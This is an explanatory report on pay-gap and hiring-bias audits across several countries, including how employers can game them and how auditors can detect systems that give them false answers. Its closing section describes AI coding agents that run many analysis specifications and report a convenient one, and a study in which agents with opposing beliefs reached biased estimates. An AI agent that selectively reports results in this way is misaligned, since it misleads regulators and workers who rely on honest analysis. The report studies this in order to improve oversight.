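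Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on Member States to enforce Pay Transparency Directive* (2026) reports that on 8 June, the day after the deadline, the Commission called on governments to enforce the directive. Davies describes another commitment to enforcement on 22 July. But Euractiv found that by 18 September the Commission had opened no formal proceedings over the directive. A week later, the Commission sent letters of formal notice, the first step towards taking a government to court, over missed deadlines for other EU laws. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) lists the laws concerned, which include rules on energy, repairs, toys and human trafficking, but not pay transparency.

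The European Trade Union Confederation had already complained, through its deputy general secretary, Isabelle Schömann, that the Commission had first turned its attention to many directives with later deadlines, according to Politis' *EU Urged to Act on Gender Pay Gap Rules*.

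## What other state-run and state-mandated pay tests have achieved

The EU directive lets each employer choose its own model for justifying a gap, or use none. Switzerland instead supplies a standard regression, and the United States used to run its own regressions on federal contractors' payrolls. Iceland had private auditors certify how employers set pay, while Britain and Denmark only require employers to disclose average gaps.

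### Switzerland's standard equation

Logib, the Swiss pay-analysis tool, is free and runs in a web browser. A company with at least 50 usable employee records enters one month's payroll, and the tool fits the equation set out in the Federal Office for Gender Equality's *Methodological approach of Logib Modules 1 and 2* (2024):

log of full-time pay = constant + education + potential experience + potential experience² + years of service + skill level + professional position + gender

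Skill level has eight grades and professional position has five, from no management function to senior management. Smaller companies can use a separate module based on job evaluation.

Potential experience is a person's age minus their years of education minus six. A 40-year-old with 14 years of education has 20 years of potential experience, even if she spent five of them at home with children. If women take more career breaks than men, and breaks lower pay, Logib will attribute some of the resulting pay gap to gender.

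The equation leaves out performance ratings and occupation. It includes skill level and position, which the employer assigns, so it can't detect whether a company graded women's jobs too low or refused to promote women. According to the Federal Office for Gender Equality's *Standard Analysis Tool Logib Module 1* (2026), the analysis cannot rule out discrimination against individuals or groups within the company.

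### How a 5% gap came to count as a pass

Swiss law forbids any pay discrimination, however small, but Logib has had a 5% threshold since a pilot with five companies in 2004. *Summary of the basics of the tolerance threshold in equal pay analyses* (Gajta, Liechti and colleagues, 2023) traces the threshold to an early version of Logib's equation that included only education, service and potential experience. The 5% was an allowance for everything the equation left out. Officials meant to drop it once they had added job-related variables and a closer examination of suspicious cases, but they kept it after adding skill level and position.

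Until 2024, a company failed the test only if its pay gap exceeded 5% by a statistically significant amount, so the company with 50 men and 50 women in the earlier example could pass with a measured gap of almost 10%. The Federal Office for Gender Equality's *Adjustment of the tolerance threshold in 2024* says that official checks often missed gaps of up to 10% for this reason.

The office therefore dropped one of the two significance tests. An employer now fails if its gap is above 5% and differs significantly from zero. For the company in the example, this lowers the smallest failing gap from about 10% to about 6%. A company with 25 men and 25 women, and the same variation in pay, could still pass with a gap of 8%.

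The office expects the new rule to produce only a few false alarms per thousand analyses. It also introduced a voluntary target of 2.5%, the limit that legal experts consulted by Gajta and colleagues had favoured. Companies that want federal contracts must still meet the 5% limit.

### Few employers fail, and many skip the test

The share of employers that fail depends heavily on the data source. Gajta and colleagues found that 8% of the employers in almost 300 official reviews had exceeded the threshold, and only 3.3% of those reviewed since 2019. In two studies that applied the same threshold to the national earnings survey, the figures were 19% and 25%. Companies that bid for public contracts have a reason to correct their pay before a review, which may explain some of the difference. Authorities also check the data in a review, so some of the failures in the survey may reflect data errors.

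Since July 2020, every employer with at least 100 employees has had to analyse its pay, have an independent party check the analysis, and tell its employees the result. The law provides for no government checks or penalties. An employer that passes once never has to repeat the analysis.

*Zwischenbilanz der Umsetzung der Artikel 13a bis 13i des Gleichstellungsgesetzes (GlG)* (2025), an interim review by the Swiss Federal Office of Justice, reports a survey of all 6,028 employers covered by these duties. Of the 2,404 that answered, 81% had met the duty to analyse their pay, 68% had arranged the check, 49% had met the duty to inform employees, and 45% had done all three. Of those that ran an analysis, 85% used Logib.

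The justice office suspects that only about a fifth of all the employers complied fully. That estimate in effect counts every employer that didn't answer as non-compliant. Researchers telephoned 15 of those that didn't answer and learned that 12 had at least run an analysis, but found no sign that any had met all three duties.

Three quarters of respondents reported no gender effect on pay, about a fifth reported one within the permitted range, and 1.2% had exceeded a threshold. *Lohngleichheit* (2025), by the Swiss small-business federation (Schweizerischer Gewerbeverband), concludes that there is no systematic pay discrimination and stresses that over 80% of respondents met the duty to analyse their pay.

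The second point is correct, but it concerns only one of the three duties. The survey can't support the first point, because employers reported their own results and those that had passed may have been more willing to answer. "No gender effect" in Logib also means only that the gap was not statistically significant, and a company of 100 people could get that result with a gap of several per cent.

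Most respondents needed between one and three working days for the analysis, and three quarters spent less than 4,000 francs, so time and cost are weak reasons for skipping it. Some of those that hadn't done it said they already paid women and men equally, which the analysis was meant to check.

Only a third of respondents planned to repeat the analysis within four years, although new hires, promotions and reorganisations can create a new pay gap. The whole duty expires in 2032, and in June 2026 the Council of States, the upper house of parliament, voted to keep that date, according to blue News' *No mandatory pay equity analyses after 2032* (2026). Its committee had split five to five, and the committee's president cast the deciding vote. The majority wanted to wait for a government evaluation of the duty's effects, promised for 2027, according to the committee's report, Kommission für Wissenschaft,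 Bildung und Kultur des Ständerates' *Abschaffung der Sunset-Klausel im Gesetz über die Gleichstellung von Frau und Mann* (2026).

### Whether Logib narrowed the gap

Swiss national figures are consistent with an effect but don't prove one. The justice office's figures imply that the unexplained part of the pay gap was about 8.6 percentage points in both 2018 and 2020, then 7.8 points in 2022. Le News' *Switzerland's gender pay gap shrinks to its lowest ever* (2026) gives 6.5% for 2024. Most employers required to analyze their pay had to finish by June 2021, so the timing fits. But the figures also cover small companies, which were exempt, and the raw gap had already been shrinking.

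The best-known causal study, Vaccaro's *Can Policy Directly Reduce the Unexplained Gender Wage Gap?* (2017), examines an earlier and weaker policy. From 2006, the government asked companies with at least 50 employees to check their pay with Logib, and it could inspect those that won public contracts. The study compares companies just above and just below 50 employees, before and after 2006. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a difference that appears only after 2006 should be due to the policy.

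The main sample contained about 33,000 company observations from the national earnings survey between 1996 and 2010. Each company had at most 100 employees, including at least five men and five women. Vaccaro estimated the unexplained pay gap at each company and found that the policy reduced the average gap by 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3. Vaccaro found no sign that companies had changed their size to stay below 50 employees.

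This would be a remarkable success for a policy enforced so lightly. Between 2003 and 2014 the authorities checked only 43 companies and penalised none. Companies may have responded to the recommendation itself, or to seeing their own gap for the first time, but the study can't separate these effects from the threat of inspection.

The estimate also depends on the specification, rising to 5.4 points without controls for industry. When Vaccaro analysed the two periods separately, with those controls, the gap at larger companies was 2.3 points higher than at smaller ones before 2006 and 7.3 points lower afterwards, which implies a change of 9.6 points. More seriously, Vaccaro tried many ranges of company size around the cut-off and explains in a footnote that the published range is one where the effect was statistically significant. Choosing a sample this way makes a chance result more likely,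 so the study is suggestive evidence at best.

### Iceland certified the pay system

Iceland's equal-pay law, in force from 2018, required employers with at least 25 employees to adopt a pay system that met a national standard, ÍST 85, with documented procedures and gender-neutral criteria for pay decisions. A private certification body then audited the system and issued a certificate valid for three years. Companies with 25 to 49 employees could later choose a simpler confirmation from the Directorate of Equality. By June 2026, 569 employers with 111,640 employees had certificates, according to Ísland.is' *Equal pay system*.

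A certificate therefore means that an employer has a sound procedure for setting pay. The employer could follow it consistently and still have a large pay gap between, say, its mostly male engineers and its mostly female administrators.

*Tailoring the tool to reality or the reality to the tool?* (2022) used official wage data from 2012 to 2020 to compare pay in certified and uncertified organisations that took part in the wage survey throughout. The gender pay gap fell by almost eight percentage points over the period, but the trend was much the same in both groups. The study could not confirm that certification had any direct effect.

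This doesn't prove that certification failed. Many of the uncertified organisations were legally required to get a certificate soon and may already have been adjusting their pay. The data also end only two years after the law took effect. The study suggests that public debate about the standard may have helped narrow the gap everywhere.

Later figures also leave the effect of certification in doubt. Statistics Iceland (2025) reports that the raw gap in hourly pay fell from 13.9% in 2019 to 9.3% in 2023, while the adjusted gap fell only from 4.4% to 3.6%. Most of the improvement was therefore in the part of the gap explained by factors such as differences in the jobs women and men do. Certification could have contributed if employers re-evaluated jobs done mainly by women and raised the pay for them, but women moving into better-paid jobs would have the same effect.

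The 2022 study also interviewed all four certification bodies, which saw certification as a step forward but complained that the government had given them too little guidance. The study raises the concern that the standard lends legitimacy to pay differences that come from occupational segregation. That would again confuse explained gaps with justified ones.

In government surveys between 2019 and 2023, employers with certificates were generally satisfied and said the system had increased trust in how they set pay. But many found certification expensive and needlessly complicated, especially in small organisations, according to Dómsmálaráðherra's *Frumvarp til laga um breytingar á lögum um jafna stöðu* (2025), the justice minister's draft bill to abolish certification. The standard had not been updated since 2012.

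Iceland's parliament abolished certification from 1 September 2026. Ísland.is' *New Requirements for Reporting on the Gender Pay Gap* (2026) explains that employers with at least 50 employees must now send the Directorate of Equality a job classification and a pay analysis every three years, and a plan for correcting any unexplained gap. They must also show employees the results. BSRB, a federation of public-sector unions, did not oppose ending certification but questioned the higher size threshold, which exempts employers with 25 to 49 employees. The new system puts more weight on the gap itself, though employers still classify their own jobs.

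### Screening by labour inspectorates

In Portugal, employers already file an annual return that includes each worker's pay, sex, occupation and qualifications. Under a 2018 law, the labour ministry uses these returns to calculate pay differences within each company, by occupation and level of qualification. The labour inspectorate can then order an employer with at least 50 workers to submit, within 120 days, a plan for evaluating its pay. The employer has a year to carry out the plan, and the law presumes that any difference the employer fails to justify is discriminatory.

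The employer doesn't choose whether or how to run the first test, so it can't avoid a bad result by not testing. The calculation is crude, since two people with the same occupation code may do quite different work. But the employer only has to explain the result, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would if the same figure were used to decide guilt.

Spain introduced a looser rule in 2020. Employers must keep a register of average and median pay by sex for each type of job, which inspectors can examine. An employer with at least 50 workers must give a reason if one sex earns at least 25% more than the other on average. Under the decree, giving a reason does not rule out discrimination, a point the Icelandic certificate left open. Most unequal pay would fall below the 25% threshold, which is far less strict than the directive's 5%.

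### The end of US contractor audits

For decades the US Department of Labor analysed pay at companies with federal contracts. Its authority came from Executive Order 11246, signed in 1965, which forbade contractors to discriminate. The government's case against Oracle grew out of this programme.

Under guidance issued in 2018, investigators first grouped employees in similar jobs, following the contractor's own pay structure where that was reasonable. A regression normally required at least 30 employees in a job group, including at least five from each demographic group being compared. The model controlled for factors such as experience and education. Before including a factor such as performance ratings, investigators could test whether discrimination had affected it. They generally pursued a pay gap only if it was at least two standard errors from zero, which is close to the usual 5% significance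 level.

This approach could fit each company much better than Logib does. But investigators made many of the choices case by case, so a contractor could dispute each one, and Oracle did so successfully.

President Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025, which ended these reviews of pay by sex and race. Federal laws against pay discrimination still apply to contractors, but enforcing them depends largely on workers who complain or sue.

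Some states collect pay data themselves. California requires private employers with at least 100 employees to report each year how many people of each sex and race work in each job category and pay band, along with their average and median hourly pay. The figures don't account for experience or education, so they are more useful for choosing which employers to investigate than for deciding a case. Illinois requires larger private employers to obtain an equal pay certificate from the state by submitting pay data and a statement that they comply with the law.

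### Disclosure without a model

Britain and Denmark don't ask employers to adjust their pay gaps, yet the evidence that their laws changed pay is stronger than the evidence for Logib or Icelandic certification.

Since 2006, Danish employers with at least 35 employees have had to give their staff pay statistics broken down by sex. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen and colleagues, 2022) compared companies with 35 to 50 employees with slightly smaller ones, before and after the law. The pay gap narrowed by about two percentage points, or 13% of its previous size, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Productivity fell, but so did the wage bill, and profits didn't change.

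Britain goes further by making employers with at least 250 employees publish their gender pay gaps. *Wage Responses to Gender Pay Gap Reporting Requirements* (2021), by Jack Blundell, also compares employers on either side of the size threshold and finds that the gap narrowed by 1.6 percentage points, again mainly through men's pay. In a student paper on France's gender equality index, Vorster found a relative gain for women of 3.7 points, also mainly from lower pay for men.

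After disclosure, women at these companies earned more relative to men, but their wages mostly didn't rise. The smaller gap can still be fairer, since an employer that had been overpaying men would correct it this way.

Publication also makes it easy to see who has ignored the law. Only ten British organisations missed the deadline for 2024–25, according to Wired-GOV's *Update on gender pay gap reporting for 2024-25*, and the regulator wrote to the chief executives of all ten. The regulator can seek a court order and an unlimited fine. In Switzerland, where most employers have to report only to their own staff and face no penalty if they don't, about half of those surveyed did not report. The British calculation is also simpler, but that probably matters less than the difference in enforcement.

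### What a fixed official model gains and loses

A fixed model lets outsiders compare employers and examine the test itself. Because every Logib analysis uses the same equation, economists could simulate how often the test would wrongly flag an employer. According to Gajta and colleagues, they put the risk at 0.2% under the old rule and at less than 0.8% if the threshold fell to 3%. The government publishes the code, and the dispute over the threshold took place in public. Outsiders can't examine a model this way if an employer's consultants built it for one payroll and never released it.

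The employer also has fewer choices to exploit in its official Logib result, because it can't try 20 sets of controls and keep the one with the smallest gap. But it still grades its own jobs, so it keeps some discretion over the data that go into the regression. Vaccaro reports no sign that employers had changed these grades to comply, but hardly anyone was checking the results at the time.

The main drawback is that Logib's model may not suit a particular company. Suppose a company has 50 men and 50 women who are alike in everything Logib records. Engineers earn 10% more than purchasing specialists, and women and men in the same occupation earn the same. If 40 of the men but only 10 of the women are engineers, Logib reports a gap of 5.6% and the company fails. This is a false alarm if a shortage of engineers justifies the premium. But if the company has undervalued the specialists' work,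 Logib has detected a problem that controlling for occupation would have hidden.

Adding more controls wouldn't settle which it is. Expert evaluations of Logib advised against adding them because most of the proposed variables could themselves reflect discrimination or would be too hard for companies to record neutrally. Switzerland instead tolerates a gap of up to 5% from every employer. A company that simply underpays women by 4% therefore passes, while the company in the example fails even if its engineers really are scarce.

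The original Swiss plan was better. Officials would have run the same standard regression on every employer to find suspicious cases, then looked at what was particular to each of those companies before deciding whether it had discriminated.

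## How audited organisations can game an audit

Even when the state sets the equation for measuring the pay gap, as Switzerland does, the employer grades the jobs and supplies the data. Most other audits leave the employer many more choices, some of which alter the reported gap without changing anyone's pay.

Suppose a company must report its pay gap for one month of the year and may pick the month. If it picks June because its accounts close then, it is using discretion the law gives it. If it calculates the gap for all twelve months and reports the smallest, it is choosing strategically. It still breaks no rule, but the figure no longer represents the year. If it leaves ten low-paid women out of the June file, it is deceiving the auditor.

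All three companies might publish the same number. The best evidence that a company chose its month innocently is when it made the choice. If it fixed the month before seeing any results and keeps to it every year, it can't have picked that month for the result.

### Moving a pay gap without changing pay

The choice of categories affects the result most. In the imaginary company with technicians and customer advisers, putting the two jobs in separate categories reduced the gap from 6.1% to zero.

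An employer can also hide a pay gap by choosing which pay components to report. If women and men both earn 40,000 in base pay, but men receive average bonuses of 4,000 and women 2,000, the gap is 4.5% in total pay and zero in base pay. Disney's published ratios cover base pay. The EU Pay Transparency Directive makes this harder to exploit by requiring employers to report basic and variable pay separately.

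An employer that can choose its reporting date may be able to report a smaller pay gap if its workforce changes during the year. For example, a company might have 50 men and 50 women who all earn 50,000. Each September it hires ten trainees on 30,000, and this year all ten are women. Its mean gender pay gap is zero in June and 6.7% in October. Both figures are correct, and the trainees may be fairly paid, but the company can choose to report the June figure. Reports under the EU directive cover a whole calendar year, which makes this harder.

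Outsourcing removes people from the comparison. Suppose a company employs 100 men and 80 women earning 40,000 each, and 20 female cleaners earning 25,000 each. Women earn 7.5% less than men on average. If a contractor takes over the cleaners at the same wage, the company's gap falls to zero. The gap within each category of workers doesn't change, because the cleaners were the only people in theirs. A cleaner also loses a legal option, because EU law generally lets her compare her pay with that of another employer's staff only if a single source, such as a collective agreement, sets both.

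An employer can also ask several consultants for a trial analysis and choose among them. Their answers may differ greatly, since on the same Swiss payroll data some matching estimates were half the figure from the standard decomposition. In the United States, employers often commission such work through lawyers, whose advice they generally don't have to disclose to an opponent. This confidentiality makes it safer to look for problems, but it also lets employers hide what they find. DLA Piper suggests a "privileged review" of existing hiring audits to find and fix gaps before they become liabilities.

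There is little evidence that employers do these things on purpose, partly because a published gap doesn't show what other figures the employer could have reported. Vaccaro found no sign of manipulation in Switzerland, but the authorities there penalised nobody, so employers had little reason to manipulate their results.

### France's equality index

French employers have more reason to care about the exact figure. Each year, those with at least 50 employees must publish an equality score out of 100. An employer that stays below 75 for three years risks a penalty of up to 1% of its payroll. For companies with more than 250 employees, the score has five parts:

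| What the index measures | Points | Condition for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Pay gap among people of similar age and job category | 40 | no gap beyond an allowance |
| Shares of women and men who got an individual raise | 20 | at most 2 points apart |
| Shares of women and men who got a promotion | 15 | at most 2 points apart |
| Raises for women returning from maternity leave | 15 | every eligible woman got one |
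| Women and men among the ten best-paid employees | 10 | at least four of each |

The allowance can hide much of a company's pay gap. A company sorts its employees into four age bands and four broad job categories, takes up to five percentage points off the gap in each group, and averages what is left. If women earn 9% less than men in every group, the counted gap is 4%, which earns 36 of the 40 points. With full marks elsewhere, the company scores 96. If women earn 15% less, it can still score 87.

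The national average score was about 88 in 2024. The French statistics office, INSEE, found that women in the private sector earned 14.2% less than men in 2023 for the same working time. Both figures can be right because much of the national gap comes from women and men holding different jobs. Among people in the same job at the same employer, INSEE put the gap at 3.8%, which would fall within the allowance. An employer can therefore get a high score by following the rules, so a high score is not evidence of cheating.

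The Haut Conseil à l'Égalité, an official advisory body, has criticised the allowance. Other rules are also generous. The index measures how many people got a raise but not how large it was, so a raise of ten euros a month counts as much as one of 500. The pay comparison leaves out any group with fewer than three women or fewer than three men, which excludes the most segregated jobs.

Employers can also lawfully choose the 12-month period that the index covers. After consulting the works council, they can also replace the four broad job categories with their own job classification, which lowers the allowance to two points. Suppose a company has a gap of 12% in every broad category and 3% in every group of its own classification. With the broad categories, the counted gap is 7% and the company scores 33 points. With its own classification, the counted gap is 1% and it scores 39. The company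 can calculate both scores before it chooses, though the finer comparison may well be the better one.

None of this means the index had no effect on pay, since Vorster found a relative gain for women.

The government plans to replace the index with the EU directive's seven figures when it implements the directive, which it had not done by mid-September 2026. The directive has no total score, so companies won't be able to offset a pay gap with good marks for promotions, but they will still define their own categories.

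### Who decides whether New York's law applies

Employers judge for themselves whether New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, covers them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

The law applies if an employer choosing whom to interview gives a software score 40% of the weight, experience 35% and education 25%. It doesn't apply if the weights are 33%, 34% and 33% and the score never overrules anyone, even though the same software scores the same applicants. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers with identical models can therefore have different legal duties.

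The 18 audits found among 391 employers are hard to interpret for this reason. Only 267 of those employers were advertising jobs in New York at the time, and 14 of them had posted an audit. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers had begun to avoid the tools. Avoiding them is lawful and may be sensible, but the people who screen applicants instead don't need a bias audit.

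Some employers appear to have held back audit results. Several auditors said clients had paid for audits of tools the law covers, then declined to post the results. One employer took down an audit with impact ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups and didn't answer when the researchers asked about it, though it may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that remained online were below 0.8, although auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level.

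Withholding an audit is illegal if the law covers the tool and the organisation still uses it, but the penalty may cost less than a discrimination suit.

From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants about AI tools used in employment decisions but won't require audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. An employer that ran three tests would naturally submit the one with the best result, and the claimant would have to find out about the other two.

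### What a published hiring audit can leave out

New York's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers and jobs, which can change the audit's result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about four million applications that the vendor pymetrics scored between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model trained for each position either recommended them or did not. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

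US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a statistically significant adverse impact ratio below 0.8, after correcting for the number of positions tested. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a pooled audit would have missed the problem. This could have happened without anyone intending it. The company's researchers had earlier published pooled results that raised no concern, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

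The New York rules also allow "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the audit reports they collected. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another audit's data gave every group the same selection rate, so neither audit measured how the tool treats real people.

For tools that give scores, the audit compares the shares of women and men who score above the median, even if the employer uses a different cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 people, of whom 14 are men. The audit reports a ratio of 1.0, but women are interviewed at a rate of 6% and men at 14%, a ratio of 0.43.

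### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and identified one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The Comptroller didn't establish that all 17 broke the law. Because every company in the sample had posted an audit, neither review could catch an employer that should have posted one and didn't.

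Complaints were no better a way to find such employers. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line, and that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Its position is weak because a shortage of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most complaints don't reach the department.

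The department has since become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The division's analysts could do more than read posted audits if they can get data that the employer or vendor hasn't selected.

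### Checking answers against private data

In many AI audits, the auditor sends a system test cases and studies its answers, but has to trust that the system gives everyone else the same answers. Researchers have found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently during a study than before it, and that data Meta had given to scientists contained inconsistencies. Such discrepancies can come from mistakes, so they don't prove deception, but an auditor needs a way to notice them.

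An audit of limited size cannot fully certify a system that may change afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) shows that a larger audit reduces the room for such changes without removing it. The practical question is how much an auditor can detect and what resources that takes.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor collect its own cases with known correct answers and keep them secret. The auditor then tests whether the system accepts both groups equally often and whether its answers are close enough to the correct ones to be believable.

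Suppose the auditor has 200 past loan applications, 100 from men and 100 from women, and knows who repaid. It expects an honest lender's answers to disagree with these records in at most 30 cases, or 15%. The lender's real system disagrees in 20 cases and accepts men 20 percentage points more often than women. To show equal acceptance rates, the lender would have to give false answers in at least 20 cases. If the real system was right in all 20 of those cases, the disagreements rise to 40 and the auditor catches the lender. But if five or more of the false answers happen to match the records, the lender can pass with 30 or fewer disagreements.

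Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give a formula for the chance of detection. It depends on two distances:

- *d* is how far the auditor's records are from the nearest set of answers that treats both groups equally.
- *t* is how much disagreement the auditor tolerates.

The chance is zero when *d* is zero and approaches certainty as *d* approaches *t*. If the records show no gap between the groups, an equal result looks normal, so the second test can't expose a false one. A tighter tolerance makes false results easier to catch, but it also makes true results more likely to be flagged as false.

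The formula assumes that every system within the tolerance is equally likely, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. In a large dataset, nearly all the possible systems lie so close to the limit that a few false answers push them over it. A well-built real system may be much closer to the records, so it could give more false answers without exceeding the limit.

The method also fails if the company knows the auditor's data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that such a company can always pass both tests. The auditor therefore can't use a public benchmark, and would have to replace its private cases from time to time, since the company sees some of them in each audit.

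In hiring, the harder problem is that the auditor may not know the right answers, because its records may show only whom managers hired in the past. If those managers favoured men, an employer that has honestly corrected its system will make decisions that don't match the records, and may look dishonest. Loan repayments are better evidence, but they exist only for people who got a loan.

### Comparing two sources

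An auditor that doesn't know the right answers can still check whether two sources of information about the same system agree. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) compares the answers a company gives through its official audit channel with a source the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see.

The two sources rarely match perfectly, even when the company is honest. The user data might lack gender, for instance, so that the auditor has to infer it from first names and sometimes gets it wrong. The auditor therefore has to work out how many mismatches honest errors would produce and raise the alarm only if there are clearly more. If the matching is right with probability *p* and the company has altered a share *g* of its answers, then:

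chance of a mismatch = *g* × *p* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *p*)

The first term covers altered answers that the matching exposes, and the second covers honest answers that it gets wrong.

In a test on US census data, guessing gender from names was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 comparisons, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches. It would produce 13 or more only about 3% of the time, so that is a reasonable threshold for flagging a company. A company that had altered 10% of its answers would produce about 19 mismatches on average, and the auditor would catch it more than 90% of the time. If the company had altered only 5%, the auditor would catch it only about half the time. In the paper's own experiment, the auditor detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 such comparisons out of 750 queries.

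These calculations require an accurate value for *p* from a source other than the company. If the company persuades the auditor that matching is less reliable than it is, altered answers will look like ordinary errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore say auditors should estimate *p* from censuses, surveys or other outside data.

Pay auditors can use the same idea more simply. A union could compare its members' payslips with the file the employer gave the auditor. Since each payslip belongs to a known person, almost every mismatch would be worth asking about. But the members who volunteer their payslips may not be typical, and the comparison would miss anyone who appears in neither source, such as outsourced cleaners.

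### Letting the state do the calculation

A regulator can calculate the pay gap itself, as Portugal's labour ministry does from employers' annual returns. The employer then can't choose which month to use, which pay components to count or which adviser does the calculation. It could still falsify the return, but employees may notice if their recorded pay is wrong, and a false return to a tax or social security office carries its own penalties.

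The EU directive lets member states compile six of its seven figures from tax or social security data. The French government has proposed to do this with the payroll returns that employers already file each month. Employers have to supply the seventh figure, the pay gap within each category of workers, because those records don't show which jobs are of equal value. Employers would therefore keep control of the one figure that can trigger a joint pay assessment.

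Administrative data also have weaknesses. Working hours may be missing or wrong, which matters where many women work part-time. The employer usually assigns the occupation codes. Outsourced workers appear under the contractor's name, so the regulator would need to link the two companies to see that the cleaners at both are mostly women.

Regulators have no ready-made source of data for auditing hiring. Rejected applicants don't appear in an employer's tax returns, so a regulator would have to make vendors hand over their recommendations along with applicants' stated race and gender. Bommasani and colleagues show what such access can reveal. Their agreement with pymetrics gave the company no power to edit or veto the research, but pymetrics had agreed to share its records, and a vendor that expected a bad result could have refused.

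### Checking again after deployment

A hiring tool can change after its audit even if nobody intends to deceive. The vendor may retrain the model, the employer may raise the cut-off, or different people may apply. With one audit a year, a harmful change that happens at a random time goes unexamined for six months on average. With monthly checks, the average delay falls to about two weeks.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a fair system, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Keeping the yearly risk at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% per test, which makes real problems harder to detect. An auditor can ease this trade-off by using the stricter rate for formal findings and collecting more data when signals are weaker.

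A repeat audit can detect changes in a system only if the auditor sees new data from the system in use. New York requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones.

Even a real difference between two years' audit results can be hard to interpret. Audits often don't identify the version of the tool, so a reader can't tell whether the software or the applicants changed. Some employers and auditors also post each new audit at the old web address, which erases the previous one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend version numbers, permanent copies and a central public archive.

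Vendors could also keep every version of a model and the data it scored. Because the pymetrics models always give the same score for the same input, Bommasani and colleagues could rerun them on stored data and see what each would have recommended. An inspector could do this for a random sample of past applicants and compare the results with the decisions those people received, to find out whether the archived model was the one the employer had used. The sample would have to come from the applicants themselves, since a vendor that had swapped the model could also have rewritten the record of its decisions.

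## AI agents that carry out the statistical analysis

An employer that wanted a different answer about its pay gap once had to pay another consultant. Now an AI agent with access to the payroll can write the code, fit the models and draft the report, then repeat the work with different analytical choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent ran 100 specifications on a dataset in roughly 15 minutes, at a cost of about $1.68.

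An agent can analyze the same payroll in many reasonable ways. It might choose among three samples (all staff, full-time staff, or everyone below senior management), two measures of pay (base or total), five sets of controls and four statistical methods. That makes 120 combinations, and running them all would cost about $2.

Suppose only six of the 120 specifications give an adjusted gap below 1%. An agent that picked one specification at random would have a 5% chance of reporting one of those six. If it tried 30 at random and reported the smallest gap, the chance would be 83%. A reader of the final report couldn't tell whether the agent had tried one specification or 30.

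Nobody seems to have published a test of AI analysts on payroll data, or measured how far an agent's choices would change the estimated pay gap. The closest studies concern immigration, football referees and hospital prices. Applying their results to pay audits is a plausible inference, because a pay analyst makes the same kinds of choices about samples, controls and models.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

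Miao and colleagues gave each agent a dataset, one of four research questions and a belief about the answer. The questions were how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposing one. The researchers told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and asked none of them for a particular result.

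The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and worked in ten rounds. In each round an agent fitted ten models, recorded the results, and used everything it had found so far to choose the next ten. After the last round it picked one of its 100 models to report.

On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with 42 human research teams with known views who had analysed the same survey data. The teams estimated how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 points, with each side leaning towards its own view. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap.

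The agents' reports also looked far more conclusive than the humans'. Dividing each estimate by its standard error measures how clearly it differs from zero. The two groups of agents were nearly nine times as far apart on this measure as the two groups of humans.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so that any link with welfare attitudes could only be due to chance. The opposing agents still disagreed, by 0.8 points.

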